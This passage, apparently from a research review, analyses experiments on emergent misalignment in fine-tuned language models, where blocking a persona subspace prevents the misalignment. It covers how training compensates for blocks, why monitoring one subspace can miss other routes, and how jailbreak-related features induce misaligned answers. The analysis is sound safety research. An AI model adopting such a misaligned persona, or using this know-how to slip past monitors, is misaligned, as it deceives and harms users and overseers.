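Nadaf measured these rates after lifting the blocks, using 83 groups of test questions and three training runs per condition. The answers from the model trained with the persona block were also more coherent. Training on dangerous sports advice gave a similar result, with 25.9% misaligned answers without the block and none with it.

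The random control had the same number of dimensions in the same layers, but it was less important to the model. A random four-dimensional subspace contains on average less than 0.1% of the activations' squared size, and the persona subspace contains much more. The control therefore rules out the possibility that removing any four dimensions would prevent misalignment, but not the possibility that removing any four *heavily used* dimensions would. Nadaf acknowledges this, and also that the control used only one random subspace.

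### Did the block stop the model from learning?

The block was supposed to leave the narrow task intact. Nadaf measured this as adherence, the share of answers about finance that showed the trained recklessness. Adherence fell from 0.902 to 0.000, although Nadaf had decided in advance that it should fall by no more than 5 percentage points.

This weakens the claim that the block removed only a mediator. If the block prevented the model from learning anything from the risky advice, it would have removed the cause itself, just as if Nadaf had deleted the training examples. Misalignment would then disappear however the advice normally causes it.

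The fall in adherence doesn't prove that this happened, because adherence and misalignment come from the same alignment score. Anything that makes the model's answers much better aligned will lower both. It also isn't reassuring that a model trained on harmless examples kept an adherence of 1.000 under the block, because its task required good alignment.

Recklessness about money may also be part of the persona, in which case no block could remove the persona and keep the task. Or the block may have removed the model's ability to represent bad characters of any kind. Nadaf didn't test whether the blocked model could still play such a character on request, which would have helped distinguish these explanations.

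Lifting the block before the test adds another uncertainty. The model learned with the persona component set to zero, but the component was present again when the model answered the test questions. If the component still had the original model's careful value, it might have suppressed bad behaviour that the model had learned. Comparing the model's answers with the block on and off would help check this.

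*Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) provides better evidence that a block can be selective. Drake and Eberstadt trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on insecure code while removing a single persona direction. This reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to 1.6%, while removing a random direction reduced them only to 4.4%. The model still wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the random control, so it had learned much of the narrow task. But this was a single training run with low rates of misalignment, and some misalignment remained.

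### Forming a behaviour and expressing it

When Nadaf trained the model normally and blocked the subspace only while it answered, misalignment fell by 36% (95% interval 17% to 52%). A random block had almost no effect. The subspace thus seems necessary for the behaviour to form, but the trained model can show most of it with the subspace blocked.

These findings are compatible. Suppose training makes two changes to the weights. The first adds 10 percentage points of misalignment by acting through the persona subspace. The second adds 18 points without acting through that subspace, but occurs only once the first has begun to affect the model's activations. Blocking the subspace during training would then prevent all 28 points, while blocking it afterwards would remove only the first 10, or 36%.

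In the example, the subspace mediates the second change during training but does not carry that change's effect when the model answers. A developer who wants to prevent misalignment needs to know what happens during training. Someone who monitors a finished model needs to know which routes are still active, because monitoring only the persona subspace could miss the 18 points.

The 36% may also underestimate how much the intact model uses the subspace. Later layers may partly make up for the missing signal, as the backup heads did in GPT-2 small, and blocking the subspace at three layers may leave some of the persona representation in place elsewhere.

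### Adding the representation without the data

For the third test, Nadaf added the main direction of the subspace to the activations of the original model, which had never been trained on the bad advice. A dose of 0.30 shifts the activations in a layer by 30% of their typical size.

| Dose | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% |

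Adding a random direction at these doses produced no misaligned answers. At a dose of 0.50, fewer than 5% of the answers were coherent, so tests at higher doses are of little use.

The 45.4% result shows that the representation can produce misalignment without the data, but not that the data produce misalignment mainly through it, because the largest dose may exceed the shift that training causes. To measure the natural indirect effect, one would add exactly the shift found in the fine-tuned model. If that shift matched a dose of 0.20, the effect would be 5.6 points. Because the effect rises steeply with dose, small errors in measuring the shift would change the estimate considerably.

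Drake and Eberstadt copied a persona direction from one model into a second model that shared only its pretraining. This raised the rate of misaligned answers to 2.8%, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The second model never had the first model's fine-tuning, so other effects of that fine-tuning can't explain the increase. The effect was much smaller than Nadaf's, but the two studies used different models, directions and doses.

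### Why blocking the weight changes did nothing

Nadaf also applied the projection to the weight gradient, which determines how each training step changes the weights. In the low-rank correction BA, B determines which directions the correction can write to, and this filter prevented B from changing along the persona subspace. The rate of misaligned answers was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the filter.

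The filter on the weights stops the correction from writing to the subspace directly, but the correction can still write to other directions, which later layers may turn into a signal in the subspace. The block on activations removes any signal in the subspace at three layers, whatever produced it. So training data may act through a representation even if none of the weight changes point along it. The experiments also trained different sets of weights, so each result is best compared with its own control.

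With the reverse filter, which allowed only changes along the subspace, 11.5% of answers were misaligned and adherence fell to 0.507. Changes along the subspace can therefore produce some misalignment, but they aren't necessary for it.

Editing the weights after training didn't work either. Nadaf removed the subspace from the matrices that write to it, then measured how large an injected dose was needed to make misaligned answers more probable again. The threshold was 0.15, the same as in the unedited model. When Nadaf extracted the persona representation again, about 97% of it lay within the subspace that the edit was meant to remove.

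### When training compensates for a block

Drake and Eberstadt found that subtracting a persona direction during training made misalignment worse. In a 32-billion-parameter model fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice, removing the persona direction while the model answered cut misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction left it near 22%. In a 7-billion-parameter model, they instead subtracted a fixed amount of the persona direction throughout training, and misalignment rose from 24% to 50% on average over three runs. When they subtracted random directions, it was between 15.5% and 19.4%.

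The two experiments differ in model size, timing and operation, so timing alone may not explain the opposite results. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensated for the subtraction. Suppose a model fits the bad advice best when its activation along the persona direction is 3. Ordinary training teaches it to produce 3. If the researchers subtract 4 at every step, it has to produce 7 to end up with 3. When the subtraction stops, the activation is 7, so the persona is stronger than it would have been without the intervention.

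Projection avoids this problem. It sets the activation to zero whether the model produces 3 or 7, so training does not push the model to produce more. But training can still build a substitute elsewhere. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) analyses this mathematically for a trained network that loses a useful representation. The blocked directions receive no gradient, so the original representation stays frozen. But losing it raises the loss, which immediately creates a gradient that begins to rebuild the representation in the directions that remain open.

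Ustaomeroglu and Qu found something similar in *BLOCK-EM* (2026) when they penalised changes to selected sparse autoencoder features linked to misalignment. The penalty worked for one pass through the training data, but misalignment returned with longer training. They then froze all the layers after the penalised one, and misalignment still returned without any change to those layers. Their preferred explanation is that earlier layers learned to send a similar signal through features or directions that the penalty didn't cover.

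During training, the weights can change in response to the block, so the model may end up using a route it would never have used otherwise. This differs from the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues studied in finished networks, where the weights stay fixed.

The data may therefore normally act through a representation even if the behaviour survives when that representation is blocked during training. As in the earlier example where either the cause or the mediator was enough, the data may produce the behaviour by another route once the block is in place, and the total effect may not change at all.

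In Nadaf's experiment, misalignment did not return after a second pass through the data. The rate was then 0.02% with the block and 25.3% without it. This may be because an exact projection at three layers is harder to get around than a penalty on selected features. But the result would be the same if the block had prevented the model from learning the bad advice.

### The same data can take different routes

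The training method also affects whether the data act through the persona. Drake and Eberstadt trained the same 32-billion-parameter model on identical insecure code with either low-rank or full fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers was 3.4% after low-rank fine-tuning and 0.3% after full fine-tuning. Low-rank fine-tuning moved the activations towards the persona direction, while full fine-tuning moved them away from it.

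In a series of low-rank runs, misalignment fell from 10.4% at rank 1, where the weight update is most constrained, to 1.3% at rank 64. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a highly constrained update uses the existing persona because this is an easy way to fit the examples, while a less constrained update can learn to write insecure code without it. In support, they found that adding the persona direction reduced the loss on insecure code at the start of training but made almost no difference after full fine-tuning.

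Full fine-tuning can cause misalignment, and did so in about 22% of answers after training on bad medical advice. Other researchers have reported emergent misalignment in GPT-4o after full fine-tuning on insecure code. The first arrow in the persona graph therefore depends on the training method, the model and the examples. Blocking the persona during full fine-tuning of this Qwen model on insecure code could reveal little, because there is almost no misalignment to prevent.

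### One persona or several?

The experiments also leave it unclear whether there is a single mediator. Nadaf found that training on medical, financial and sports advice shifted the model's activations in similar ways, with a similarity of 0.90 against 0.11 for a random comparison. Drake and Eberstadt found much less similarity between persona directions from models trained on code and on the same three kinds of advice. After they corrected for directions in which activations vary a lot anyway, the similarities ranged from 0.03 to 0.27.

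Part of the disagreement comes from the measure. For financial and sports advice, Drake and Eberstadt's figure fell from 0.57 to 0.04 after the correction. They also found that removing the code-trained model's persona direction did not reduce misalignment in the medical model. Blocking one direction could therefore fail because the data act through a related direction, even if the general persona explanation is right.

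Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to represent different characters. They had models answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. In a large Qwen model, the activations for different characters varied in fewer directions after training on insecure code.

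If this is right, the mediator could be both which character the model adopts and how well it distinguishes between characters. These measurements show that training on insecure code changes the model's representation of characters more than training on secure code does. They don't show that this change causes the misaligned answers. Showing that would require intervening on the representation.

### From the representation back to the data

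A persona representation that exists before fine-tuning must come from earlier training. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for kinds of text that might have produced it. They compared models trained on subtly harmful advice with models trained on good advice about the same subjects, and selected the sparse autoencoder features that differed in relevant ways. They then strengthened these features one at a time in the aligned models.

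About a fifth of the selected features could cause misalignment. The strongest, which responds to attempts to make an assistant drop its restrictions, made 62% of answers misaligned in Gemma 3 27B, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Features chosen at random from the same pool of strongly shifted features had almost no effect.

The researchers next ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated 23 of the features that could cause misalignment. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercion and sarcastic opinion pieces.

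This ranking shows which text activates the features, but not which text created them. A villain story written after a model finished training could rank highly even though it contributed nothing to the model. The four models' pretraining data are secret, so Vetter and colleagues used a public collection that is probably similar. They describe the attribution as correlational.

To test whether such documents can cause misalignment, they fine-tuned models on 1,000 of them, lightly edited and paired with suitable user prompts. They also had GPT-4o mini write new prompts and answers based on the same documents. With the same learning rate, Gemma 3 27B gave these results:

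| Training examples | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Edited web documents | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Model-written examples based on them | 10.4% | 9.6% |

Model-written examples based on *random* documents produced only 4.0% misaligned answers. The subject matter of the selected documents therefore contributed to the effect, but the form of the examples mattered too. GPT-4o mini changed both the format and the wording, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

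The web documents did affect the proposed mediator. In separate runs on the unedited documents, training increased the targeted feature's activation for 21 of the 23 features. Yet the human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment. The shift may have been too small, or the persona may affect the model's answers only when the examples link it to the role of an assistant.

It is also hard to detect misalignment in a model that mostly writes nonsense. In one run on edited documents, a Llama model gave 3 misaligned answers out of 240, or 1.25%. But only about 41 of the 240 answers were coherent, and the 3 misaligned ones make up 7% of those. The first percentage counts incoherent answers as not misaligned, and the second selects on coherence, which training affects. Training on random documents had similar results, so the incoherence was not specific to the persona-related text.

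### Splitting an example's influence into two pathways

Another method tries to separate a training example's effect on internal features from its effect on the output. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied why a small Llama model refuses some requests. They fitted a linear model that predicts refusal from 75 sparse autoencoder features:

w = K⁻¹Fᵀr, where K = FᵀF + λI

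F contains the feature activations for a set of test prompts, and r contains the log-probabilities that the model begins its answer with "I can't". The vector w gives each feature's weight in the prediction, and λ keeps these weights from becoming too large.

The researchers then took one training step on a single example and measured the changes in F and r. The change in w is approximately

Δw ≈ K⁻¹(ΔFᵀr − ΔK·w) + K⁻¹FᵀΔr

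The first term is the feature pathway, and the second is the output pathway. For a feature linked to requests about religious and ethnic groups, training on refusals of harmful requests changed the activations about as much as training on answers to harmless ones. The refusals had a larger effect on the output, so they changed the feature's weight more.

The formula's output term includes changes that reach the output through the feature, so it isn't a direct effect, and the formula isn't a mediation analysis even though it resembles one. Suppose there is one feature, the model always computes r = 2f, and λ is zero, so w = 2. A training example raises every activation f by 10%, which also raises r by 10%. The whole effect on refusal goes through the feature, but the formula gives −0.2 for the feature pathway and +0.2 for the output pathway. Their total of zero is correct, because the relationship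 between f and r hasn't changed.

The linear model is also only a rough description of the network. It correctly predicted whether the network would refuse for 64% to 70% of new prompts, while always guessing the more common outcome was right for 50% to 68%. Habibi and colleagues used the method to flag training examples that mainly affected unintended features, and people then chose which to remove. Retraining without them raised accuracy on 200 test prompts from 79.5% to 84.0%, although the model had scored 85.0% before this fine-tuning. The experiment had no matched random control, so removing other examples might have helped as much.

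### What the model learned and what the probe learned

Path-specific effects can also help to interpret probes, which read information from activations. A probe may succeed because the language model learned something, or because the probe learned the task from its own training examples. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, treat these as separate paths from the rules that generated the text to the probe's accuracy:

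rules → language model → probe's accuracy

rules → probe's training examples → probe's accuracy

Jin and Rinard trained a language model on programs that move a robot around a grid. The training data gave the robot's first and last positions but not the ones in between. They used a probe to test whether the model's activations represented those intermediate positions. Directly isolating the path through the model's representations would require retraining the model on programs with different rules while keeping the probe's task the same. Jin and Rinard show that it can be enough to keep the same model and train a second probe to predict the positions that different rules would produce.

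If the first probe is more accurate, the language model must have contributed something, provided that the alternative rules meet two conditions that ensure the second probe's task is not simply harder. This shows that the first path has a positive effect, but not how large it is. It also doesn't show that the language model uses the positions when it writes a program. Showing that requires intervening on the activations.
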